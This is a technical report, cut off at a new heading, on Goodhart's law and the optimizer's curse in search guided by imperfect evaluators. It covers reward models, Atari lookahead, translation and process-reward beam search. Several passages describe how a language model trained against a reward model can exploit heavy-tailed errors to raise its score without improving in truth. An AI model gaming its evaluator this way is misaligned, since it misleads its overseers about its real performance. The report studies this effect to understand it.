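Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a term coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, combines this law with the optimizer's curse. The worry is that a powerful AI system maximizing an imperfect measure of human values will tend to find the places where the measure is too high.

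In the article's example of unequal noise, five actions are worth \$10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of \$2. Five others are worth −\$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of \$100. Choosing the action with the highest estimate selects a bad one about 90% of the time and yields about −\$17 on average, compared with −\$5 for a random pick. With only one action of each kind, the same rule selects the bad one 38% of the time and yields about −\$1.50 on average, so the smaller search is better than a random pick.

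*Goodhart's Curse* says that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the problem. It also says the problem is mild if scores and true values are jointly normal and positively correlated, because picking the highest score is then still the best strategy.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of its error. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

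Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model a search as a random choice among all options that score above a threshold, and ask what happens as the threshold rises. They assume that true values and errors are independent and prove two results:

- If the errors are subexponential and true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the choice returns to the ordinary average. Errors are subexponential if an extremely large sum of two of them nearly always comes from a single huge one.
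- If the chance of an error above $t+1$ becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above $t$, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

Power-law errors can meet the first condition, normal errors meet the second, and Laplace errors meet neither. If true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are Laplace with a scale of 1, the expected true value levels off at 1.

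The main theorem of Kwa and colleagues is about training. Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model while penalizing it for moving away from its original behaviour. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the language model can raise its average score without limit, at almost no penalty, by very occasionally giving a response with an enormous score. Its true performance may not improve at all.

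They also examined two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. This is somewhat reassuring, but samples of 16,000 and 30,000 texts reveal little about rarer errors. They searched for those with an optimizer, which found only small increases in score, but they acknowledge that a stronger optimizer might find more.

Even light-tailed errors can make more search harmful if they aren't independent of the true value, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. True values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores options exactly if they are worth more than 1 or less than −1, and adds wide, unbiased normal noise to the rest. As the threshold rises, almost all the options above it come from the noisy middle group, because options with very high true values are even rarer than large errors.

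The paper gives 0 as the limit of the expected true value, which appears to be a mistake. Normal errors still favour the best options within the noisy group, so the limit should be 1. The example still supports the point, because the expected true value would grow without bound if the errors were independent and normal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and define four outcomes:

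| Outcome | As the threshold on the score rises |
| --- | --- |
| No Goodhart effect | The score stays informative and the expected true value reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation between score and true value vanishes, but the expected true value still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected true value stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The expected true value falls to its minimum |

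In the example with good and bad candidates, the strong form occurs when scores are normally distributed and noisier for the bad candidates. Laplace and power-law errors both produce the weak form, even though extra search is harmless with Laplace errors and can be harmful with power-law errors.

Majka and El-Mhamdi first take true values and errors that are jointly normal. If their variances are $a$ and $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the expected true value above a high threshold $m$ is about

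$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and covariance $c = 0$, this is $0.80m$. Raising $c$ to 0.2 lowers the result to $0.73m$, and lowering $c$ to −0.2 raises it to $0.94m$. The result stays positive as long as true values vary more than errors. If errors vary more, a strongly negative covariance can make it negative. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, it is $-0.25m$, because better options get lower scores on average.

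Their second case produces the strong form. True values average 1 with a minimum of 0, errors follow a power law, and large errors occur mainly on options of low value. In one version, options that score above 100 are worth only about 0.0001 on average. A lighter error tail makes the true value fall faster, because in this example it also ties large errors more closely to low values.

### A formula for the largest useful pool

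In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for the number of candidates beyond which search should start to do harm. They assume that one candidate is good, the other $n-1$ are bad, and all have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$.

The chance that a normal error exceeds a high level $t$ is roughly $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. Among $m$ errors, about one will exceed $t$ when $m\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$ equals 1, which gives $t=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. This is the approximate score of the best of $m$ bad candidates. The single good candidate has an expected score of $D$, so it stays ahead on average as long as

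$$D > \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad n < 1+\exp\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The limit is about 8 candidates if $D$ is twice $\sigma$, and about 91 if $D$ is three times $\sigma$. Dalal and colleagues conclude that improving the evaluator helps more than widening the search. They also say that searches wider than the limit are expected to do worse than taking a single candidate without selection.

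This predicted decline depends on having only one good candidate, however large the pool. A language model that gives a good answer 10% of the time will give about 100 good answers in 1,000 attempts. The highest-scoring good answer then benefits from a lucky error, just as the highest-scoring bad answer does. The table compares the two assumptions when $D$ is twice $\sigma$.

| Search width | One good candidate: random pick | One good candidate: top score | 10% good: random pick | 10% good: top score |
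| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 67% | 10% | 67% |
| 100 | 1% | 32% | 10% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 12% | 10% | 99% |

When the pool contains only one good candidate, a wider search does worse, but only because every added candidate is bad. A random pick from the same pool gets worse much faster, as the swapping proof implies. Even at width 1,000, more than a hundred times the supposed limit, the top-scored pick is slightly more likely to be right than a single answer from a model that is right 10% of the time.

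With a fixed share of good candidates, the best bad error exceeds the best good error by approximately

$$\sigma\,\frac{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}{\sqrt{2\ln n}}$$

when $p$ is below one half. This advantage comes from the larger number of bad candidates, and it shrinks towards zero as the search widens. At a $p$ of 10%, exact calculation puts it at about $0.7\sigma$ for a thousand candidates and less than $0.5\sigma$ for a million. The good candidates' lead of $D$ stays the same, so wider search keeps helping.

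Dalal and colleagues describe a single good candidate as the hardest case and accept that more good ones would help, so they treat their limit as a lower bound on the safe width. That is a reasonable use of the formula, but performance need not decline beyond a lower bound. The declines they report from experiments with a poor scorer probably have another cause, such as unequal or correlated errors.

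The formula is more useful when widening the search adds only bad candidates, for example when a program already has the one correct next step of a proof and keeps generating alternatives. It also agrees with the crossover estimate of Yano and colleagues, apart from the added 1, when good candidates have no noise. In both situations, the highest score among good candidates stays the same while the highest score among bad candidates rises.

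### What correlated errors change

Dalal and colleagues say that errors are independent "by construction", because their program samples and scores each candidate separately. But candidates that continue the same partial solution share its earlier steps, so their scores may share any error in judging those steps. Separate sampling also doesn't stop an evaluator from overrating one kind of bad answer every time.

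An error shared by all the candidates does not affect the choice, as in the chess endgame with king and rook. If a fraction $\rho$ of the error variance is shared, the noise that affects the ranking has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. When $D$ is twice $\sigma$ and $\rho$ is 75%, even the cautious formula of Dalal and colleagues gives a limit of about 2,982 candidates instead of 8. *Goodhart's Curse* lists noise that is mostly correlated across candidates among the conditions that make a large search safer.

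Errors shared only within a group are more dangerous. Suppose that, on each problem, all the good candidates share one error and all the bad candidates share another. Correct answers to a mathematics problem, for example, might be similar enough to share an error. The two shared errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, $D$ is 1, and each candidate also has a small independent normal error.

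As the search widens, the small errors matter less, and the result depends on which group the evaluator scores higher. It scores the good group higher when that group's shared error plus 1 exceeds the bad group's shared error, which happens on 76% of problems. A very wide search is therefore much better than a random pick if 10% of candidates are good, but worse if 90% are. The errors are unbiased, light-tailed and equally large in both groups, but swapping the errors of one good and one bad candidate no longer gives an equally likely arrangement.

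A learned evaluator might also have a blind spot, such as a misleading style of argument that it always scores above everything else. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has this style and all such candidates are bad. A search over ten candidates will include one, and so pick it, about 1% of the time. A search over 5,000 will do so more than 99% of the time. If the style were equally common among good and bad candidates, the wide search would do about as well as a random pick.

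The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, yet researchers have seen performance fall under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a link between error and true value explains this fall. They suggest that optimization may bring out features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

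## What experiments with learned evaluators show

In theory, more search can do harm when bad options have noisier scores, or when the evaluator repeats the same mistake. A trained network could easily have both faults, because it tends to be less accurate on inputs unlike its training data, and a wide or deep search reaches many such inputs. Most experiments have tested this indirectly, by measuring how often the search chooses well and making assumptions about the errors behind those choices.

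### A game agent in unfamiliar positions

An early example comes from Atari video games. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, started with Rainbow agents, game-playing networks that others had already trained on 50 million frames. For each action, such a network estimates the total future reward, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers added a search with three steps:

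1. It tries every sequence of $d$ actions in a game emulator, which returns the exact later frames and rewards.
2. It adds up the rewards along each sequence and the network's estimate for the position at the end, giving less weight to later amounts.
3. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

The search lowered the score in several games, sometimes to the level of random play, even though it used all the information available to the agent plus the exact next few frames. The drop was largest at a depth of one, and the most affected game was Frostbite, which has 18 actions.

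Hallak and colleagues attribute this to how the network was trained. Late in training, an agent mostly takes the actions it already prefers, so it rarely sees what follows from the others. In one frame of the game Breakout, the ball is falling and the agent should move left. The network's direct estimates are highest for moving left. But one step later, the positions after moving left get the lowest estimates, because the agent is close to losing. The positions after other actions are just as bad or worse, but few like them came up in training and their estimates are nearer to a higher average, so the search moves right.

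Two measurements support this explanation. The first is the Bellman error, the gap between the network's estimate for an action and the estimate from looking one step further. It was 1.5 times smaller for the agent's preferred actions than for the others in Breakout, and two times smaller in Frostbite. The second is how often the one-step search chose the same action as the original agent, which was 18% of the time in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite. Random choices would have matched the agent's more often, about 25% of the time with Breakout's four actions and 5.6% with Frostbite's 18. The search therefore favoured unfamiliar actions, although some of these mismatches may have been harmless.

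The Bellman error measures the score error only indirectly, because it compares two estimates from the same network. If both estimates are wrong in the same direction, the Bellman error can be small while the score error is large.

### Penalizing the unfamiliar branches

To design a correction, the researchers assumed that the estimates have independent, unbiased normal errors, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_o$ for sequences that begin with the agent's preferred action and a larger one, $\sigma_e$, for all other sequences. They also assumed that the sequences within each of these two groups are equally good. With $A$ actions and a depth of $d$, the first group contains $A^{d-1}$ sequences and the second contains $(A-1)A^{d-1}$. Because the second group is larger and noisier, its highest estimate is too high by a greater amount.

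Suppose there are four actions, the depth is two, $\sigma_o$ is 1 and $\sigma_e$ is 2. The best of the 4 familiar sequences is overrated by 1.03 on average, and the best of the 12 unfamiliar ones by 3.26. The correction multiplies the difference, 2.23, by the discount that the search applies to estimates at that depth, then subtracts the result from the unfamiliar branches.

This model also explains why a depth of one was the worst. At that depth the preferred action has only one sequence, so its score isn't inflated by choosing the highest of several familiar estimates. In Frostbite, the highest-scoring of the 17 other actions is overrated by about 1.8 times $\sigma_e$. At a depth of four, the preferred action and the other actions each have thousands of sequences. If the two groups were equally noisy, their overestimates would differ by only about 0.7 standard deviations.

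The program estimates the two noise levels from the Bellman errors at the current position. With the correction, scores rose steadily with search depth in every game tested. At a depth of four, they were often more than double the original agent's scores, and about five times as high in BeamRider. In Asteroids, the plain search did as well as the corrected one.

The researchers also tried several multipliers for the correction. This gave the corrected search an advantage, because a multiplier of zero turns it back into the plain search and a very large one turns it back into the original agent. The best multiplier should therefore do at least as well as both, apart from chance. This advantage doesn't explain scores far above both, which suggest that the correction separates useful search results from noise.

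The experiment leaves open whether the errors are unbiased, as assumed in the model. The Breakout example suggests that they are biased, since the network seems to overrate a whole class of unfamiliar positions. A penalty on unfamiliar branches would help whether or not the errors are biased.

Finally, Hallak and colleagues trained new agents with no correction. The search chose the actions from the start, so the network learned from the positions the search reached. The table compares the agents' scores after two days of training on the same hardware with those of DQN, the same learning method without search.

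| Game | No search | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids | 1,664 | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 |
| Breakout | 377 | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,398 | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 |
| Space Invaders | 1,132 | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 |
| Video Pinball | 163,720 | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 |

Scores dip at depth three in Breakout and at depth four in Video Pinball, although the researchers describe the improvement with depth as monotonic. Still, depth four beat both depth one and no search in all five games, even though the slower search left time for only about 1 million frames of training instead of 30 million. Part of the gain must come from the emulator, which provides exact rewards at more steps in a deeper search, so the scores don't show how much the evaluator improved.

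### The most probable translation

In machine translation, the evaluator can be the probability that the network assigns to a translation. The network gives a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a translation gives the probability of the whole. Programs usually look for a probable translation by beam search, which repeatedly extends a fixed number of partial translations by one word and keeps that same number of the most probable results.

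*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) replaced beam search with an exact search for the translation with the highest probability under the model. Adding a word can never raise a sentence's probability, so once the program has found one complete translation, it can discard every partial sentence that is already less probable. This made exact search practical for a standard English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search usually missed the most probable translation, even with a width of 100, and its translations were much better as a result.

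An empty sentence can win because each added word lowers a translation's probability. If each of 20 words has a probability of 70% given the words before it, the whole translation has a probability of 0.08%, so an empty sentence with a probability of 0.1% beats it. Thousands of good translations may share nearly all of the remaining probability, but the search compares them individually. Sampling from the same network would return the empty sentence about once in a thousand attempts.

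The search was exact, so search errors can't explain the bad output. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated the search with a minimum translation length and traced the problem to a bias towards short translations. This bias is systematic, so collecting more candidates would not average it out.

### Beam search over reasoning steps

Language models now use beam search to solve problems, choosing among whole reasoning steps instead of words. In the experiments by Dalal and colleagues, a search of width $k$ extends each of its $k$ partial solutions with $k$ possible next steps, then keeps the $k$ best of these $k^2$ candidates. It repeats this for up to 24 steps. At a width of one, the model writes a single solution without any selection.

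The experiments used 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic, and three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared two evaluators, perplexity and Math-Shepherd. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, per word, according to the model that wrote it, and low perplexity counted as a good score. Math-Shepherd is a process reward model, a network trained to score each step of a solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

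| Model and evaluator | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen, step scorer | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama, step scorer | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, step scorer | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

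At a width of four, search guided by perplexity changed accuracy by 0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 percentage points, while search guided by the step scorer raised it by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. The same search with the same model could therefore help or harm accuracy depending on the evaluator. The two declines are less certain than they look, because the standard errors at that width were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral.

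The experiments stopped at a width of four, where one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a single processor. With the step scorer, all three models did best at that width, so the decline predicted for a good evaluator did not appear.

Dalal and colleagues cite these results as support for their formula for the largest useful pool of candidates. The formula depends on the true quality gap between good and bad candidates and the size of the noise, but they measured neither. They inferred from the results that the limit must be very low for perplexity and at least 16 candidates for the step scorer. The results fit the formula, but they would also fit an evaluator that systematically favours fluent mistakes.

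Mistral's accuracy on high-school biology questions fell from 63.0% at width one to 59.7% at width four. In 25 cases where the single solution was right and the wide search was wrong, the wrong solution consistently had the better score. A search for high scores will usually find higher scores than a single attempt, whether its answer is right or wrong, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. A fair test would also include the cases where the wide search corrected a mistake.

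In the same subject, the scores of the two best candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of 2,770 selections. The researchers take this as a sign that the choice was close to random. They may be right, but two equally good steps would also have similar scores.

They suggest subtracting an estimate of the overrating from the top score, but they haven't tested this. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score wouldn't change the ranking. The Atari correction worked because it penalized one group of options more than another. A correction for reasoning steps would also need a way to tell which scores deserve less trust.

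### Step scorers outside their training domain

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared beam search with sampling methods on five sets of questions. The step scorer's training data came from one of these sets, the mathematics benchmark MATH. A small Qwen model generated the solutions. The main beam search kept five partial solutions, generated five next steps for each, and ranked the extended solutions by the product of their step scores.

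They also trained a second evaluator to predict whether a partial solution would succeed. A model wrote ten continuations of each partial solution in the training data, and the evaluator learned to predict the fraction that reached the right answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the methods.

| Method | MATH | Olympiad | Science | Common sense | Logic | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
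| One solution | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| Majority vote of 25 solutions | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Beam search by step scores | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Same search, then a majority vote | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 57.0 |
| Beam search by predicted success | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| Guided sampling, then a majority vote | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 64.5 | 63.1 |

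Beam search guided by step scores helped on the two mathematics sets but did worse than a single solution on the other three. It lost 11 points on the science questions, even though it generates far more text, more than 30 times as much on MATH.

Most of the damage happened at the end of the search. Taking a majority vote among the finished solutions, instead of choosing the highest-scoring one, raised the average from 46.0% to 57.0%. The beam must often have contained several solutions with the right answer that the evaluator ranked below a wrong one.

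Another difficulty is that the scorer judges whether a step is correct, not whether it is useful. One example problem defines a sequence of numbers and asks how many terms of a related sequence can be prime. The beam search kept writing out further terms of the first sequence. These steps were correct and scored about 1.000, but the search never reached the argument that solves the problem. If the true value of a partial solution is its chance of leading to the right answer, the scorer overrates every correct but pointless step. Scoring by predicted success instead of correctness raised the average by 12.7 points.

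This may help explain why the step scorer in Dalal and colleagues' experiments was useful beyond mathematics. The training labels for Math-Shepherd also came from sampled continuations, so its scores may be closer to predictions of success. But the two studies differ in many other ways, including the models and the questions.

Fadeeva and colleagues propose guided sampling as an alternative. The model writes one possible next step, and the program accepts it with probability $(VQ)^\alpha$, where $V$ is the step score, $Q$ is the predicted chance of success and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the program relies on them. After five rejections, the program picks one of the five steps at random, favouring those with better scores. The program produces five complete solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

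A larger $\alpha$ makes acceptance depend more on the scores. A step with $V=Q=0.95$ is about 1.25 times as likely to be accepted as one with $V=0.9$ and $Q=0.8$ when $\alpha$ is 1, and 9.6 times as likely when $\alpha$ is 10. Average accuracy rose from 59.5% at an $\alpha$ of 1 to 63.1% at 10, then fell slightly to 62.5% at 20.

Guided sampling's gain over beam search has several causes. It uses both evaluators, generates its solutions independently and takes a vote. In a fairer comparison, where both methods used only the step scorer and took a vote, guided sampling averaged 61.8% and beam search 57.0%.

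The researchers also increased the search budget on 100 questions from each of three sets by raising the number of partial solutions and the number of next steps together from one to eight. Beam search guided by step scores started to get worse when both numbers reached about five on the olympiad problems and about three on the science questions, but it remained competitive on MATH. With only 100 questions per set, the sampling error on each accuracy figure can be as large as five points, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

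Sampling doesn't protect against an evaluator that consistently gives the wrong idea higher scores. One question asks whether the word "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically. The step scorer gave higher scores to solutions based on a connection in meaning, and guided sampling produced the wrong answer. A majority vote without any evaluator produced the right one.

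### How small errors add up over many steps

The longer a solution is, the more chances an evaluator's errors have to misdirect the search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows when small errors become large ones. In its setting, a model writes a text one piece at a time, and an evaluator estimates the average quality of the finished texts that could follow. The aim is to sample each finished text in proportion to the model's probability of writing it times its quality. If the evaluator makes no errors, choosing each piece in proportion to its probability times its score achieves this exactly.

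The first example shows what happens when the evaluator is slightly wrong. The model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the goal is to sample evenly from the strings without a *c*. The evaluator correctly gives a score of zero to any string containing *c*, but it overrates by 10% the strings that end in *a*. At each step the program therefore writes an *a* with probability $1.1/2.1$, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

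The effect is hard to see in a short string, but in a string of 10,000 letters the expected number of a's is 5,238 instead of 5,000, a difference of almost five standard deviations. Total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, is about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. It grows because the program acts on a new error at every letter, even though the score of each partial string is never more than 10% too high.

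Every string in this example still meets the goal of having no c. The errors matter if the program needs a representative sample rather than just one valid string.

In the second example, the evaluator's scores arrive one step late. The program has to write strings of 0s and 1s, and better strings have more 1s, so a 1 should appear about 73% of the time. Because each score reflects only the earlier digits, both choices for the next digit get the same score, and the program writes 1s only half the time. The following score still shows whether the chosen digit was a good one.

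Rohatgi and colleagues therefore designed a method, VGB, that sometimes erases the last piece instead of adding another, with probabilities that depend on the scores. They prove that for a broad class of errors this prevents the damage from growing with length. VGB also did better than simpler sampling methods in tests such as writing balanced brackets and generating test cases for Python programs. Even without erasing, the errors don't build up if the evaluator is consistent, meaning that its scores are exactly right for some slightly different goal.

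Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, study the case where the program always keeps the highest score. They call a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the right answer. They assume that each score has a bounded bias and independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and that both limits shrink or stay the same in later steps. With $g$ viable candidates and $b$ others, the chance of choosing one that isn't viable is at least

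$$\Phi(a)^g\left[1-\Phi\left(a+\frac{\Gamma}{\sigma}\right)^b\right]$$

for any number $a$. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal error is below $x$, and $\Gamma$ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any other before noise. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate has an error above $a\sigma$. The second is the chance that at least one of the others has an error large enough to pass them all.

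With 4 viable candidates, 12 others and a lead of $2\sigma$, the best choice of $a$ gives a lower bound of about 1.8% on the chance of an error. If the same conditions held at each of 20 steps, the program would go wrong at least 30% of the time, because it keeps only one candidate and can't recover. Keeping $w$ candidates reduces the risk, because the program then goes wrong only if $w$ errors of this size happen together.

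The calculation assumes that early mistakes are permanent. A language model can sometimes correct a mistake later, so fewer partial solutions may be hopeless than in the example. Joo and Klabjan didn't measure how many were hopeless in their experiments, or check whether the noise was normal and independent.

### Artificial noise and similar candidates

Errors are often similar on similar solutions, and the method that Joo and Klabjan propose is meant for this case. It keeps a set of candidates with high scores that also differ from each other. If $S$ is the total score of the set, the program maximizes

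$$S - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}}$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of candidates $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1, and $B$ is an estimate of how large the scorer's errors are. The sum includes each candidate's similarity to itself, which is 1. Two identical candidates therefore carry a penalty of $2B$, and two completely different ones a penalty of about $1.41B$. The program will accept a different second candidate even if its score is up to $0.59B$ lower.

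On two mathematics benchmarks, this changed accuracy by −0.2 to 4.4 points compared with ordinary step-scored search. That is some evidence that similar errors on similar candidates were a problem, although diversity could also help for other reasons. The assumption that similar solutions have similar errors seems reasonable, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

The researchers then added independent normal noise to the step scores on 100 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced accuracy by a relative 12.7% for ordinary search and 1.4% for the new method. In a similar test by Fadeeva and colleagues, beam search's performance fell more than guided sampling's on the science questions.

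Tests like these show how well a method copes with one fairly mild kind of error. The swapping proof showed that, for a single choice, independent noise drawn from the same distribution for good and bad candidates can at worst make the choice random. The errors that made beam search worse than a single solution on the science questions must have been of a different kind, which adding random noise doesn't reproduce.

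### Search that kept improving

Joo and Klabjan's experiments also provide some of the best evidence that more search with a learned evaluator can keep helping. Their baseline, a step-scored search without the new method, kept the best quarter of the candidates at each step. The table shows its percentage accuracy with budgets of 16 and 64 candidates. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition.

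| Benchmark | Qwen, 16 | Qwen, 64 | Phi, 16 | Phi, 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 87.4 | 87.5 | 88.9 | 91.4 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.9 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 6.7 |

Accuracy rose with the larger budget in all eight comparisons. Some of the gains are small, and each AIME set has only 30 problems, but the consistency makes it unlikely that the larger budget generally reduced accuracy. A search can still use its budget poorly even if it improves as the budget grows. According to the paper, ordinary step-scored search often does no better than writing complete solutions and choosing the one with the highest score. On MATH-500 with 16 candidates, for example, Qwen got 75.2% with that simpler method and 72.4% with step-scored search.

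One likely reason for the improvement is that the scorer was designed for mathematical reasoning and all the problems were mathematical. Fadeeva and colleagues found that beam search held up best on MATH, the benchmark closest to their scorer's training data.

Another possible reason is that the search always kept one candidate in four, whether 4 out of 16 or, with the larger budget, 16 out of 64. The beam searches that got worse kept $k$ out of $k^2$, or one in two at a width of two and one in eight at a width of eight. A wider search of that type selects more strictly at every step, so a candidate needs a more extreme score to survive. None of these studies varied the number of candidates and the strictness of selection separately, so they can't show which of the two caused the declines.

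## Searching over hypotheses by approximate plausibility

A program that searches for the most plausible hypothesis picks the one with the highest score, so the optimizer's curse applies to it. The earlier proof requires only that the error in each option's score average zero, so it holds for hypotheses as well as investments.

Nau's theorem about minimax doesn't apply to hypothesis search. In his trees, errors build up as the program alternates between one player's best move and the other's, but a hypothesis search has no opponent. Programs often do build a hypothesis in steps, for example by adding one causal link at a time, and choose between partial hypotheses along the way. The path-finding experiments are a closer match because they also involve one decision maker making a sequence of choices based on estimates.

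The true value of a partial hypothesis depends on the purpose of the search. If the program is searching for the single most probable hypothesis, the value is the probability of the most probable completion. If the program is averaging over hypotheses, the value is the total probability of all the completions.

Unlike most other options, hypotheses also have a prior that falls steeply with length. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible hypotheses and, under the prior described at the start, halves the probability of each one. Extending the search to longer hypotheses therefore gives large errors more chances to occur, but the added hypotheses also have lower prior probabilities.

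### Prior penalty against score error

The following calculation is original to this report. It assumes that:

- there are $2^L$ hypotheses with a length of $L$ bits, each with a prior penalty of $L\ln 2$ nats;
- all the hypotheses fit the data equally well;
- the score errors are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$ nats at every length.

With $m=2^L$, the earlier approximation for the highest of $m$ normal errors, $s\sqrt{2\ln m}$, gives the luckiest hypothesis of $L$ bits a net overrating of about

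$$s\sqrt{2L\ln 2} - L\ln 2$$

This is its lead over a hypothesis with no penalty and no error. The first term grows with the square root of the length and the second grows in proportion to the length, so the penalty eventually exceeds the first term. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the net overrating peaks at $s^2/2$ nats, when $L$ is $s^2/(2\ln 2)$. It falls to zero when $L$ is $2s^2/\ln 2$, four times as long.

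When $s$ is 3, the net overrating peaks at 4.5 nats at 6.5 bits and disappears at 26 bits. Halving the evaluator's error would reduce the peak to about 1.1 nats, because the peak is proportional to the square of $s$.

The approximation is somewhat too high when there are few hypotheses, so the table uses the exact average of the highest error instead, again with $s = 3$.

| Length in bits | Number of hypotheses | Prior penalty in nats | Average highest error | Net overrating |
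| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 1.8 |
| 22 | about 4.2 million | 15.2 | 15.4 | 0.2 |
| 26 | about 67 million | 18.0 | 16.9 | −1.1 |

The table covers each hypothesis length separately. If hypotheses of every length compete at once, the luckiest one has a median lead of about 5.0 nats, which makes it look about 150 times as probable as it should relative to an exactly scored rival. This error is serious, but it stops growing as the search reaches longer hypotheses. Extending the search from 22 bits to 1,000 bits will almost always leave the winner unchanged.

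The prior in this calculation assigns each of the $2^L$ hypotheses of length $L$ a weight of $2^{-L}$, so every length has a total weight of one and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Increasing the penalty per bit by 10% makes the sum finite and lowers the approximate peak from 4.5 to 4.1 nats.

The second assumption favors long hypotheses, most of which would fit real data badly. If only $2^{L/2}$ of the hypotheses of each length $L$ fit as well as the best short one, the approximate peak halves to 2.25 nats, and the net overrating disappears at 13 bits. However, some false hypotheses will fit the data better than the true one by luck, and the prior penalty has to offset that luck as well as the score errors.

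### Errors that outgrow the penalty

The third assumption matters most, because a long hypothesis may well be harder to score than a short one. Suppose each bit adds an independent error with a standard deviation of $c$, so that a hypothesis of $L$ bits has an error of $c\sqrt{L}$. The net overrating then becomes about

$$L\left(c\sqrt{2\ln 2} - \ln 2\right)$$

Both terms now grow in proportion to the length. If $c$ is above 0.59 nats, the net overrating increases with length without limit, so the program chooses worse when it is allowed to consider longer hypotheses. With a $c$ of 0.7, the luckiest 100-bit hypothesis has a net overrating of about 13 nats.

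Hypotheses that begin the same way share some of these errors. Standard results on branching random walks show that this sharing lowers the highest total error but doesn't change its growth rate per bit, so the threshold remains 0.59.

A greedy search is much less vulnerable to scoring errors. If the program adds one bit at a time and keeps the better-scoring of two continuations, errors raise the score by an average of $0.56c$ per step, which is the mean of the higher of two normal errors. This exceeds the penalty of 0.69 nats per bit only if $c$ is above 1.23. When $c$ is between 0.59 and 1.23, an exhaustive search would favor long, overrated hypotheses, but a greedy search would not.

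The tail of the errors matters too. If the chance of an error above $t$ falls as $e^{-t/b}$, the highest of $2^L$ errors is about $bL\ln 2$, and the net overrating is

$$(b-1)\,L\ln 2$$

The penalty exceeds the overrating at every length when $b$ is below one nat, but above one nat the net overrating grows without limit as length increases. With a $b$ of 1.5, it is about 10 nats at 30 bits and 21 nats at 60 bits.

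### A limit that doesn't require independence

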